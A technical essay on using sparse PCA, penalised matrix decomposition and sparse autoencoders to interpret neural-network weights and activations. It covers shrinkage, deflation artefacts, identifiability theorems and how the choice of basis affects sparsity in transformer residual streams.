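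In the example, the elastic net would repair the split by keeping all five neurons together, but only if they are standardised. On the raw activations, its solution is again a soft-thresholded copy of v, and a large enough L1 penalty produces the same (3, 1)/√10 on neurons 1 and 2. However, standardising discards the differences in how strongly the neurons take part.

Zou and Hastie correct for the ridge penalty's extra shrinkage by multiplying all the coefficients by 1 + λ₂, but this does not remove the distortion from the L1 threshold.

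Even a complete group may be less informative than it looks. *Projection sparse principal component analysis* (2016) objects to thresholding ordinary components because the variables it keeps can be highly correlated and so carry much the same information. The elastic net is designed to include such variables. If a group contains twenty neurons that fire together, their correlation can't show whether a mechanism uses all twenty or uses only one while the other nineteen follow the same input.

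### Undoing the shrinkage

Zou's remedy, the adaptive LASSO, gives each coefficient its own penalty, inversely related to a first estimate of its size, so small coefficients shrink much more than large ones. In the simplest version of the rule, the threshold for an entry is a constant divided by the entry's size. With the smallest constant that removes neuron 3 from v, the rule gives neuron 1 about 2.6 times the weight of neuron 2, and the factor captures 69.3% of the matrix. This is slightly closer to the truth than PMD's result, which has a ratio of 3 and captures 67.6%.

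Zou proves that the adaptive LASSO has the "oracle" property. With enough data and a suitable penalty, it finds the right variables and estimates their coefficients as well as if we had known beforehand which variables mattered. The guarantee needs a good first estimate, which is hard to get when variables far outnumber observations. The leading singular vector, the obvious first estimate for a weight matrix, can be useless. In the four-neuron layer with two blocks of 3s, the vector's entries are all equal, so every neuron gets the same penalty and the adaptive LASSO becomes the plain one.

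Statisticians have also questioned how useful the oracle property is. Pötscher and Schneider (2008) find in *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* that the estimates usually have distributions far from normal, even in large samples, and that tuning the method for correct selection slows its worst-case convergence. *Beyond the Oracle Property* (2025) adds that the property covers coefficients that are exactly zero or relatively large, but not small nonzero ones. Nearly all the weights in a trained network are nonzero and many are small, so the guarantee is weakest for the small weights that an analyst of networks would need it to cover.

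A more direct repair keeps only the factor's support (its nonzero coordinates) and estimates those entries again without a penalty. *Generalized power method for sparse principal component analysis* (2008) does this with an SVD of the selected columns. In the example, refitting changes the first factor to (0.81, 0.58), which restores the ratio of 1.4 and raises the captured share to 74%. An L0 constraint that allows two nonzero entries gives the same factor without refitting, because it limits the number of nonzero entries but doesn't shrink them.

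Neither repair restores the missing neurons. Subtracting the refitted factor leaves (0, 0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and the next factor is (0.8, 0.6) on neurons 3 and 4, which captures 25% of the matrix. Together the two factors capture 99%, but one mechanism is still split across them.

Refitting also removes the shrinkage that keeps wrongly selected variables small. *Information criteria for structured parameter selection in high dimensional tree and graph* (2023) explains that these false positives then do more damage, so the best penalty is stricter than before. An analyst who tunes the penalty with shrinkage and refits afterwards will tend to select too many variables. For regression, *Trust, but verify* (2013) reports that refitting can help even among highly correlated variables, but can hurt when the correlation is high and the number of variables that matter is well above one. Refitting also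 improved prediction more than it improved the coefficients, which are what someone looking for a circuit wants to read.

### What subtraction leaves behind

Deflation is harmless in ordinary PCA, where removing one component leaves all the others as they were. This relies on the component being a true eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and a sparse factor seldom is. Mackey, in *Deflation Methods for Sparse PCA*, gives a two-variable case:

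```
covariance      after subtracting the factor (1, 0)
  2  1                     0  1
  1  1                     1  1
```

In the second matrix, variable 1 has zero variance but a covariance of 1 with variable 2, which is impossible for any data. One direction in this matrix has a variance of −0.62. The next round of sparse PCA would take this matrix as its input.

Projection deflation avoids negative variances by removing everything in the data that lies along the factor's direction. PMD deflates this way when it limits only v. But when two factors are not at right angles, removing the second can bring back some of the variance along the first. Mackey starts with two uncorrelated variables, each with variance 1, and removes the direction (0.71, 0.71), then (1, 0). The first step leaves no variance along (0.71, 0.71), but the second brings back a quarter of the original amount.

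Mackey's method removes only the part of each new factor that is at right angles to all the earlier ones, and searches for the factor that explains the most additional variance. On the pitprops data, with six components of at most four variables each, one algorithm explained 73.4% of the variance with PCA's deflation and 78.9% with Mackey's. Six ordinary components explain 87%. Mackey measured success by explained variance throughout, so these figures don't show whether the better-fitting components were closer to any true ones.

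Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2021), in *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part II*, take up that question with data whose true components they know. Their smallest example has three variables built from two independent signals, a and b:

```
                  variable 1   variable 2   variable 3
data                  a          a + b          b
after deflation     −b/2          b/2           b
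```

The true loadings are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71), which overlap on variable 2. Even when the first loading vector is exactly right, deflating with it moves part of b into variable 1, which had nothing to do with b. Camacho and colleagues give the example of a doctor looking for markers of a disease whose severity is b. Variable 1 would now look like a marker. A search for the best two-variable component in the deflated data cannot distinguish the correct pair, variables 2 and 3, from variables 1 and 3, because both pairs capture the same amount of variance.

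Camacho and colleagues consider such a clean case unlikely in practice. For networks, the overlap is what matters, and polysemantic neurons would create a lot of it. If two mechanisms share a neuron, deflating one can make its other neurons appear to belong to the second.

Overlap also distorts the measure of explained variance. With a and b at variance 1, the three variables have a total variance of 4. Each true component's score, computed as usual by multiplying the data by its loadings, has a variance of 2.5, so the two appear to explain 5 out of 4, or 125%. The first score contains some of b and the second some of a, so the sum counts the shared part twice. In Part I, Camacho and colleagues warned that PCA's formulas for scores, residuals and explained variance do not carry over to sparse components for this reason. Fitting both scores together by least squares gives the correct total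 of 100%.

### Better fit, worse factors

A second kind of error arises when a factor leaves the matrix's row space, which is the set of all vectors that weighted sums of the rows can produce. Zeroing entries usually pushes a factor out of it. Deflation then subtracts a direction that the data never contained, and the remainder acquires that direction with the opposite sign. Later components can pick it up as if it were a pattern. Camacho and colleagues define two diagnostics:

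- AngD is the angle between a component's loadings and the row space of the original matrix, from 0° to 90°.
- VarA is the percentage of a component's squared size that comes from directions that earlier deflations introduced. For the first component it is 0 by definition.

Camacho and colleagues suggest that values below 20° for AngD and 20% for VarA seem reasonable, but say that these cut-offs need more research. For the five-neuron matrix, whose row space is the single line along v, AngD is 35° for the first factor and 62° for the second, and VarA is 47% for the second. Both diagnostics would have flagged the false split. However, the recommended procedure calls for VarA only when components overlap, and these two do not, so anyone following it would have to rely on AngD to detect the split.

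Their main test used simulated, noise-free spectra of five mixtures of three compounds, measured at twenty wavelengths. The compounds had sparse, overlapping spectra. They gave PMD and SPCA the true number of nonzero loadings. Accuracy is the similarity between the true and estimated loadings, with 1 for a perfect match. Error is the share of the squared data that the model leaves unexplained.

| Method | Error | Accuracy, component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | AngD, component 3 | VarA, component 3 |
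|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMD, projection deflation | 0.020 | 0.975 | 0.915 | 0.478 | 46.9° | 77.5% |
| PMD, Mackey's deflation | 0.015 | 0.980 | 0.931 | 0.602 | 36.7° | 68.1% |
| PMD, orthogonal scores | 0.032 | 0.980 | 0.925 | 0.987 | 4.0° | not applicable |
| SPCA | 0.042 | 0.979 | 0.916 | 0.953 | 11.9° | not applicable |

The third row is a variant that Witten and colleagues proposed alongside PMD. It requires each component's scores to be at right angles to the earlier ones, instead of using deflation. Its third component matches the third compound almost perfectly, while the standard version's barely resembles it. Yet the standard version has the smaller error. The mistakes began with the first component, for which no method picked the right ten wavelengths, and deflation carried them into later components. When the compounds' spectra did not overlap, every method recovered them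 exactly.

The problem barely shows in the scores. The third component's scores had an accuracy of 0.884 under projection deflation and 0.913 with orthogonal scores.

The same pattern appeared in 100 random data sets of 50 rows and 200 columns, each with five overlapping sparse components and no noise. By the fifth component, the deflation methods' results lay almost entirely outside the row space, and in some data sets artefacts made up 100% of the fourth or fifth component. The methods that fit the data better were again less accurate.

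Fit is a misleading measure because deflation chooses each new component to capture as much of the remainder as possible, and the remainder includes the errors of earlier components. A component that corrects an earlier error improves the fit as much as one that finds a real mechanism. In the five-neuron example, three rounds of deflation capture 97.7% of the matrix. The variant with orthogonal scores stops after one factor because a rank-one matrix has no second output direction. It captures only 67.6% of the matrix but finds the right number of mechanisms, though it still includes only two of the five neurons.

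Camacho and colleagues also ran PMD on real data, the nuclear magnetic resonance spectra of 23 mixtures of five known chemicals, with 634 variables. They chose the number of nonzero loadings using the spectra of the pure chemicals, a reference that nobody has for a network. Even so, only two of the five components resembled a pure chemical, both imperfectly, and the other three showed little or no agreement with any. AngD and VarA were reasonably low for the two good components and higher for the rest, so here the diagnostics correctly separated the two groups without using the pure spectra.

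### Finding the factors together

If subtraction causes the errors, one alternative is to compute all the factors at once under a joint condition, usually that the loadings be at right angles. *Sparse PCA With Multiple Components* (2022) notes that deflation often violates this condition, and *A Decomposition Framework for Certifiably Optimal Orthogonal Sparse PCA* (2026) argues that the resulting components can repeat one another and inflate the explained variance. The 2026 paper gives an algorithm that enforces sparsity and right angles together and can certify how close its solution is to the best one. However, *Sparse PCA with Overlapping Supports* (2026) shows that the problem is NP-hard when supports may overlap, so no fast exact method is likely to exist for all matrices.

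Requiring orthogonal loadings is also a strong assumption about a network. Two factors that share exactly one neuron can never be orthogonal, because their dot product is the product of their two entries on that neuron, which is not zero. The true loadings in the three-variable example are such a pair, so a method that requires orthogonal loadings cannot return them. The R package *msPCA* lets the user require uncorrelated scores instead, but that condition also excludes the true loadings. Multiplying the data by them gives two scores with a correlation of 0.8, because each score contains some of both signals.

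In *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part III*, Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2025) find that orthogonal scores and orthonormal loadings both prevent large artefacts, and that the two restrict the possible solutions in a similar but "poorly understood" way. They rate SPCA as the best of the algorithms they examined, but these did not include USLPCA, which identified zeros better than SPCA in simulations by Park and colleagues.

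### A weight matrix with more neurons than channels

None of these experiments used a neural network, but the same geometry applies to network weights. Suppose a transformer layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 channels. Its output matrix has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, so its rank is at most 768. If it has that rank, its rows span a 768-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional space of neuron activity, and a sparse v over the neurons will usually lie partly outside that subspace.

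At the extreme, a factor reads a single neuron. Averaged over all the neurons, exactly 768/3,072, or a quarter, of such a factor's squared length lies inside the row space, whatever the values in the matrix. This corresponds to an AngD of 60°, three times the suggested cut-off. Factors that read more neurons can have a lower AngD if the method picks neurons that fit the rows.

The part of v outside a weight matrix's row space is a pattern of neuron activity for which the layer's output is zero. The sparse factor gives a nonzero output for that pattern. When PMD subtracts the factor, the remainder gives the opposite output, so a later factor may describe a response that the layer does not have.

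Sparse lists of channels do not raise this problem. The matrix's columns span all 768 channel dimensions, so any u lies within that span, however sparse it is. An analyst who limits u and leaves v free will get 0 for both AngD and VarA at every step. The same applies to a typical activation matrix, which has more tokens than neurons and full rank. In both cases, overlapping factors can still exchange variance, as in the three-variable example, and neither diagnostic would show it.

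When a factor is a list of neurons, a large AngD is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the factor. The output matrix is the sum of 3,072 factors, each of which reads one neuron and writes that neuron's column to the stream. These factors are real parts of the layer's computation, but most of them must lie well outside the row space, because there are four times as many of them as the rank allows. Camacho and colleagues simulated data with no more components than the rank of the matrix. If a network has more mechanisms than channels, as the superposition hypothesis supposes, an angle of 60° could belong to a true factor or a false one. Comparing it with angles from random matrices of the same shape would show only whether it is unusual.

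## When can sparsity recover the true parts?

The distortions described so far come from particular algorithms, so sparsity itself may still be a good guide to the parts of a matrix. A strong argument for this is that if the true directions in a data set have few nonzero entries, methods that assume sparsity can recover them from data on which ordinary PCA fails.

### One sparse direction in noise

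Statisticians study this question in the spiked covariance model, where each observation is a random multiple of one fixed direction plus independent noise of equal variance in every variable. *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (Johnstone and Lu, 2004 manuscript, published in 2009) proves that ordinary PCA finds this direction only if p/n, the ratio of variables to observations, shrinks to zero as n grows. If p/n stays constant, the leading component stays at an angle to the true direction no matter how much data is collected, because with so many variables it always picks up some combination of the noise.

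Johnstone and Lu's repair is to compute the variance of each variable, keep the k variables with the largest variances, run PCA on those alone, and set small entries of the result to zero. If the true direction is sparse, this converges to it even when p is much larger than n. In a simulation with 2,048 variables and 1,024 observations, the average squared error was 13 times smaller than that of ordinary PCA. They first rewrote the data in wavelets, a basis in which curves like theirs have few large coefficients, so the method depends on knowing a basis in which the direction is sparse. *Augmented sparse principal component analysis for high dimensional data* (2012) adds that the method converges more slowly than the best possible one.

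Amini and Wainwright (2009) point out in *High-dimensional analysis of semidefinite relaxations for sparse principal components* that an estimate can lie close to the true direction and still have a very different support, so a small angle is not enough for someone who wants a list of neurons. They ask how many observations it takes to find the support exactly. In their version of the model, the true direction has k nonzero entries of equal size, the noise variance is at most 1, and the spike adds a variance of β. A variable in the support then has variance 1 + β/k. A variance estimated from n observations is typically off by about √(2/n), so a small excess of β/k is detectable only when n is large compared with k².

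Suppose k of p variables are relevant and there are n observations. Amini and Wainwright prove that picking the variables with the largest variances recovers the relevant ones when n is above a constant times k²·log(p − k), and fails when n is below a smaller constant times the same quantity. No method, including an exhaustive search over all possible sets of k variables, succeeds with fewer than about k·log(p − k) observations. For 20 relevant neurons out of 4,096, k²·log(p − k) is about 3,300 and k·log(p − k) is about 170, before multiplying by the constants.

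It is doubtful that any practical method works at the lower order of n. The candidate is a semidefinite relaxation, which avoids local optima by searching over matrices instead of vectors. Amini and Wainwright show that at the lower order, any rank-one solution to the relaxation gives the correct support. They prove that a rank-one solution exists once n reaches the higher order, but they do not settle whether one exists below it. In 2013 Berthet and Rigollet gave evidence that the gap is real. They showed that a fast method for detecting sparse components close to the lower limit would also solve hard cases of the planted clique problem, which involves finding a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for those cases. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014)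 extends the argument from detecting a component to estimating it. The relaxation also requires around 10¹⁵ operations for 4,096 variables, which is a heavy computation.

### What carries over to a network

These theorems address a shortage of data that hardly arises for activations. A million tokens from a layer with 4,096 neurons give a p/n of 0.004, and Johnstone and Lu show that the error of ordinary PCA shrinks in proportion to √(p/n). The effective number of observations is somewhat smaller, because tokens from the same text are not independent.

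A single weight matrix violates nearly every assumption. The theorems require independently sampled rows and noise that is unrelated to the signal. In a trained matrix, what remains after removing one factor is mostly the layer's other learned weights. Remnants of the random starting values are closer to the noise the theorems assume, but an analyst can't distinguish them from small weights that the network uses. Amini and Wainwright also assume that the sparse direction is the strongest one in the data and that the analyst knows k. In a weight matrix, the strongest direction may well be dense, as it was in the four-neuron layer, where the leading factor read equally from all the inputs.

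So the sample-size thresholds are little help in judging whether a sparse factor of trained weights is real, and they don't cover SPCA or PMD. The better argument for sparsity in networks concerns an ambiguity that more data can't remove.

### Many factorisations of one matrix

Suppose a matrix W is the product of two smaller matrices A and B. For any invertible matrix R,

```
W = AB = (AR)(R⁻¹B)
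```

so AR and R⁻¹B reproduce W exactly as well as A and B do. This is called rotation ambiguity, although R can also stretch and skew. The reconstruction error cannot favour one pair over another, so some other requirement has to choose. The SVD requires right angles, and sparse methods require zeros.

The four-neuron layer, with 3s in two blocks and 1s elsewhere, has exactly two factors, and two of the ways to write them are:

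```
             reads from         writes to
SVD       (1, 1,  1,  1)     (2, 2,  2,  2)
          (1, 1, −1, −1)     (1, 1, −1, −1)

sparse    (1, 1,  0,  0)     (3, 3,  1,  1)
inputs    (0, 0,  1,  1)     (1, 1,  3,  3)
```

Both versions reproduce the weights exactly. Requiring sparse inputs while leaving the outputs free separates the two pairs of inputs without dropping any of the weak connections. The choice is also unique, because any mixture of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) reads from all four neurons. If the layer has two mechanisms that read from separate inputs, sparsity recovers them and the SVD does not.

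When two mechanisms share neurons, the outcome depends on how many each has to itself. Subtracting a multiple of one input direction from the other removes shared neurons whose entries are in the right proportion, but it adds all the neurons that only the subtracted direction uses. The true pair is the sparsest if the additions outnumber the removals:

| True input directions | Their difference | Sparsest pair |
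|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, −1, −1) | the true pair, with 6 nonzeros |
| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | a tie: any two of the three directions have 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, −1) | a wrong pair, with 6 nonzeros instead of 8 |

An L1 penalty can select among equally sparse directions for reasons unrelated to the network. Suppose the true directions are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Their difference is (1, 0, −3), and all three vectors have two nonzero entries. When they are rescaled to length 1, the absolute values of their entries sum to 1.41, 1.26 and 1.26. The sum is larger for (1, 1, 0) because its nonzero entries are equal, so minimizing the penalty replaces this true direction with the difference.

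Trained weights are unlikely to have several neurons shared by two mechanisms in exactly the same proportion, so subtracting a multiple of one mechanism from the other will usually remove only one shared neuron. In an exact two-factor matrix, sparsity can then recover both mechanisms if each has at least two neurons to itself. This assumes that there are no more mechanisms than the rank of the matrix and that the analyst reconstructs the matrix exactly. Approximate methods can treat near-cancellations as zeros.

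### More parts than dimensions

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. If so, the feature directions can't all be linearly independent, and the counting above no longer applies. Researchers then usually use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and other dictionary methods, which limit the number of active features instead of the number of neurons per direction. The results below concern those methods, not sparse PCA.

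Shi and colleagues separate two problems that are easy to confuse: working out which features are active when the feature directions are known, and finding the directions themselves.

The first problem depends on the spark of the set of directions, which is the smallest number of them that can be added, with nonzero weights, to give zero. Suppose at most k features are active at once. If two different combinations gave the same activation vector, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. A spark above 2k rules this out. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which sum to zero. Their spark is 3, which is enough if only one feature is active at a time but not if two can be. If all three are equally active, the activation vector is zero, as it is when none are active, so no decoder can distinguish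 the two cases.

In a space of d dimensions, any d + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Random directions reach this maximum. But checking whether the spark of a given dictionary of 4,096 directions is large enough for k = 40 could require testing more than 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 directions.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, use the spark to explain why sparse coding might work on trained networks. They consider a network that classifies inputs generated by hidden variables. Their theorem needs the following conditions:

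- At most k hidden variables are nonzero on any input.
- The input determines the hidden variables, and the labels depend on them only through a smaller set of linear mixtures, which set the log-odds of each label.
- The mixing directions have a spark above 2k.
- The network has at least as many dimensions as there are mixtures, and training reaches the best possible loss.

Under these conditions, the part of the activations that affects the output is a linear function of the hidden variables, and no two allowed combinations of variables give the same activations. The activations therefore still contain the information needed to recover every variable.

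This solves the problem when the directions are known, but an analyst of a real network has to find them. Zhou and Klindt's own simulation, which compressed 16 hidden variables into 8 dimensions, shows the difference. A LASSO that knew the directions recovered the variables almost perfectly with one, two or three active at a time. Dictionary learning, which had to find the directions too, reached a mean correlation with the true variables of about 0.86 with one active, and did markedly worse with more. With one active, the directions should be easy to find, since every activation vector lies along one of 16 lines. The data are sufficient, so the shortfall in that case must come from the learning algorithm or its penalty.

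None of the theorem's main conditions can be checked on a language model, because nobody can observe the hidden variables, compute the spark of their mixing directions, or confirm that training has reached the best possible loss. The width condition is also hard to meet. A model with 768 channels and a 50,000-token vocabulary meets it only if the true log-odds of all those tokens depend on at most 768 mixtures of the hidden variables. Zhou and Klindt prove that when a representation has fewer dimensions than there are mixtures, the best representation is generally a nonlinear function of the hidden variables.

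Another of their theorems is closer to what sparse PCA needs, because it gives conditions under which single neurons are meaningful. Each neuron ends up encoding one hidden variable if the network has exactly as many neurons as there are variables, both take only non-negative values, and training favours small activations. The proof also requires a specific distribution for the variables. In simulations with five variables, all ten runs came close to this outcome within a million steps when weight decay pushed the weights towards zero, but only three did without it. When the variables took either sign with equal probability, the match between neurons and variables fell from 0.99 to 0.05. Requiring equal numbers of neurons and variables also rules out superposition, in which a network represents more variables than it has neurons, and nobody knows how many variables a real network represents.

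Zhou and Klindt's tests on real systems are less direct. Neurons with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer counterparts in other networks. This pattern held for all twelve ordered pairs of four vision models, and more weakly for language models. That fits the theory, but a neuron could also have a counterpart because both networks learned the same mixture.

### Agreement between training runs

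In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and the same coefficients for each input, up to order and sign. This definition doesn't address whether the features are the true ones. They describe identifiability as a bare minimum, since two conflicting accounts of a mechanism can't both be right.

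They first prove that even when the directions are agreed, an activation can have more than one equally sparse description. For example, four directions in a plane could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 3) is the sum of 3 times each of the first two, and also the sum of 2.24 times each of the last two. Both descriptions are exact and use two directions, so neither the reconstruction nor the number of active directions distinguishes them. The theorem shows only that such sets of directions exist, and the set in the proof is extreme because all its directions lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active directions.

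Nelson and colleagues' positive result replaces the spark condition with a stricter one that applies only to combinations that actually occur. For the directions active on either of two inputs, the squared length of any weighted sum must be within a fraction δ of the sum of the squared weights. If δ is below 1, these directions can't cancel each other out. Two SAEs that meet this condition and reconstruct every activation almost perfectly must then nearly agree, provided that features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof checker, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

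Each SAE had 4,096 directions, 40 of them active at a time, and was trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The table gives averages over pairs of runs. The last column is the share of directions active in either run that were active in both.

| SAE version | Reconstruction error | Deviation from equal length | Similarity of directions | Shared active directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.81 | 40% |
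| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.87 | 63% |
| Penalty on the deviation added | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.86 | 53% |
| More powerful encoder added | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.80 | 38% |

On synthetic data made from random directions, the last version was almost perfectly stable, with 99.7% of active directions shared. On Pythia, it had the lowest error and the least agreement. Bringing the dictionary closer to the condition also reduced agreement on Pythia, but raised it from 52% to 59% on DINOv2, a vision model. These results don't contradict the theorem, which requires an error close to zero. The activations had length 1, so an error of 0.148 is far too large.

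Unlike the spark, the deviation can be measured on a trained SAE, which is an advance. But the measurement is an average, and the theorem requires a worst case. For a set of 80 directions, a score of 0.114 corresponds to a total deviation of about 9. A combination that cancels exactly adds only 1 to that total, so a set with this score could still contain one. Random sets of 80 directions in 768 dimensions score about 0.10 and almost never come close to cancelling. Two runs can also agree on the same wrong features, and Nelson and colleagues say that meeting their condition would not show that an SAE had found the features that generated the data.

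### Good fit without the right features

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) assume that true features exist and ask whether training finds them. In their model, activations are exact sums of feature directions with non-negative coefficients, and features are so rare that they mostly occur alone. Even then, a dictionary with more directions than features can reach zero reconstruction error without containing any of the true feature directions.

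Training can also get stuck. Take two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together, and an SAE with two units. Suppose one unit responds to both features and outputs (0.5, 0.5), while the other never responds. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, or 1 in total. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower it. A single unit can output only points along one line, and the squared distances from the two features to any line through the origin always add up to 1, so making the active unit respond to just one feature does not help either. Moving towards the interpretable solution, with one unit for each feature, lowers the error only once the silent unit starts to respond. Tang and colleagues prove that such traps exist for every achievable division of all the features among units that gives at least one unit several features.

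Tang and colleagues also built a benchmark with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. An SAE that caps the number of active units recovered 85% of the features, where recovery meant a cosine similarity above 0.95. A ReLU SAE, the type usually trained with an L1 penalty, recovered none. Its best matches had an average similarity of 0.205, compared with about 0.15 for the same number of random directions (16,000). A single benchmark isn't enough to tell whether the penalty or its tuning caused the failure. Recovery with the cap rose to 88% when they fixed some of the directions to known features, which requires information beyond the activations.

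A linear model with rare features is an assumption about how a network works. Good reconstruction does not test that assumption, and the sparsity measured in an SAE can't confirm it, because the training procedure imposes that sparsity.

### A theorem that allows a fixed matrix

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give a positive result without assuming random sampling. They write the data as X = HV, where the rows of V are features and each row of H holds a few non-negative coefficients. The features are unique, up to order, scale and splitting of one feature into several, if their directions are nearly at right angles and no two often occur together. With n features, the share of one feature's occurrences that also involve another must be well below 1/√n. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as this share approached 1/16 (1/√256).

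Language model activations probably violate this condition. For example, a feature for French articles would always occur together with a feature for French text.

The theorem allows a fixed table, so one can also try it on a weight matrix, with output neurons as the rows of X and mechanisms as the features. Sparse coefficients then mean that each neuron takes part in only a few mechanisms. Suppose a layer with 3,072 output neurons has 1,000 mechanisms, each of which writes to 20 neurons. The limit on overlap, 1/√1,000, is about 3%, but two mechanisms that share one neuron overlap by 5%. Each neuron would belong to six or seven mechanisms on average, so many pairs would share a neuron and exceed the limit. Trained weights also have both signs, while the theorem requires non-negative coefficients. The theorem therefore would not guarantee that the mechanisms are identifiable, though they might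 be, since its conditions are sufficient rather than necessary.

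## In which coordinates does sparsity mean something?

All the results so far use the matrix's given coordinates, but a vector is sparse only relative to a set of axes. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has length 1 and an L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) of 1. In suitably rotated axes, the same vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which still has length 1 but has an L1 norm of 2 and four nonzero entries instead of one. An L1 limit of 1.5 would therefore allow this direction in the original axes but not in the rotated ones.

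The SVD does not depend on the axes in this way. If an analyst rotates the inputs of a matrix, the SVD's input directions rotate with them and the strengths stay the same, but sparse factors can change completely. For example, an analyst could describe the inputs of the four-neuron layer by four new coordinates: half the sum of all four inputs, half the difference between the sums of the first and second pairs, and two other contrasts.

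```
original inputs       rotated inputs
3  3  1  1            4   2   0   0
3  3  1  1            4   2   0   0
1  1  3  3            4  −2   0   0
1  1  3  3            4  −2   0   0
```

Both matrices compute the same outputs, because the new coordinates describe the same input vector. In the original coordinates, the exact two-factor description with the sparsest inputs uses the two pairs, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). In the rotated coordinates, one factor uses only the first coordinate and the other uses only the second. These are the SVD's factors, which mix all the original inputs. Sparsity gives no reason to prefer either description, so a reason has to come from the network, if its operations treat one set of axes differently from the rest.

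### Rotating the residual stream

In many transformers, no operation singles out the channels of the residual stream, which are the coordinates of the running sum. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that rotating the whole stream leaves the model's function unchanged if the matrices around it change to match. For a stream vector h and any rotation Q, the changes are:

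```
h becomes Qh
matrices that write to the stream, including the embedding:        W → QW
matrices that read from the stream, including the output head:     W → WQᵀ
```

Each layer adds its output to the stream, and Qh + QWz = Q(h + Wz), so the rotated model's stream is always a rotated copy of the original model's. Before each read, the model normalises h, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides h by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change that value. The reading matrix then computes WQᵀQh = Wh, as in the original model.

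Most models also multiply each normalised channel by its own learned gain, which does depend on the axes. Multiplying the gains into the next reading matrix removes this dependence. LayerNorm, an older normalisation, also subtracts the mean across channels, and Ashkboos and colleagues move that step into the writing matrices. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out an exception in models that normalise a layer's output and apply gains just before adding it to the stream. Those gains are applied between the writing matrix and the stream, so an arbitrary rotation changes the function.

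In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a trained model with 200 million parameters. The rotation changed the loss much less than retraining from a different random start does.

The rotation does change every factor that is sparse over channels. The absolute values of the entries in a unit vector along a single channel sum to 1. After a random rotation of a 768-channel stream, they sum to about 22, and the maximum is 27.7. A researcher who ran PMD with a limit on the channels would get different factors from the two copies, although they behave identically.

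### Neurons and attention heads

Neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs (1, −1), the ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Since the rotation changes the result, the neurons form a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the network's operations single out.

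In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) regard these fixed axes as an obstacle, because they prevent an analyst from replacing neurons with more convenient combinations. They study bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input instead of applying a nonlinearity. For any output direction, such a layer reduces to a symmetric matrix over pairs of inputs, and the eigenvectors of that matrix can replace the neurons. In a model that classifies handwritten digits, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. For sparse PCA, the fixed axes are an advantage, because they allow a list of neurons to describe the function the network computes.

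Even with the axes fixed, their units are arbitrary. An analyst can rescale a ReLU neuron, or a neuron in the gated layers of models such as Llama, without changing the function the network computes. An L1 limit is sensitive to this rescaling, so the analyst should first put the neurons on a common scale, for example by giving their activations equal variance.

Attention heads, which move information between tokens, have internal coordinates. A head multiplies one token's vector by a query matrix and another's by a key matrix, and the dot product of the results determines how much the first token attends to the second. This dot product depends only on the product of the two matrices, so rotating the head's internal coordinates doesn't change it. The value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies, have the same symmetry. In models that use rotary position encodings, such as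 Llama, the symmetry for queries and keys is limited to rotations within pairs of coordinates. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) proposes removing both symmetries during training by adding random biases to the queries and values.

### Channels that training singles out

In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, a typical layer had 20–60 residual channels, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. If the channels were arbitrary, large features would be spread over all of them. The study measured how prone the channels were to extreme values with kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. The channels' kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

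Replacing LayerNorm with a normalisation that treats all axes alike did not remove the outliers. Models trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original, but their outliers appeared in the layers' coordinates and not in the stream's. When each layer had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished. This left the Adam optimiser as the main suspected cause. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, demonstrates the effect inside attention heads. Two transformers that differed only by a rotation within each head diverged at Adam's first step, and their query-key products ended 56% apart, whereas such copies did not diverge under plain gradient descent.

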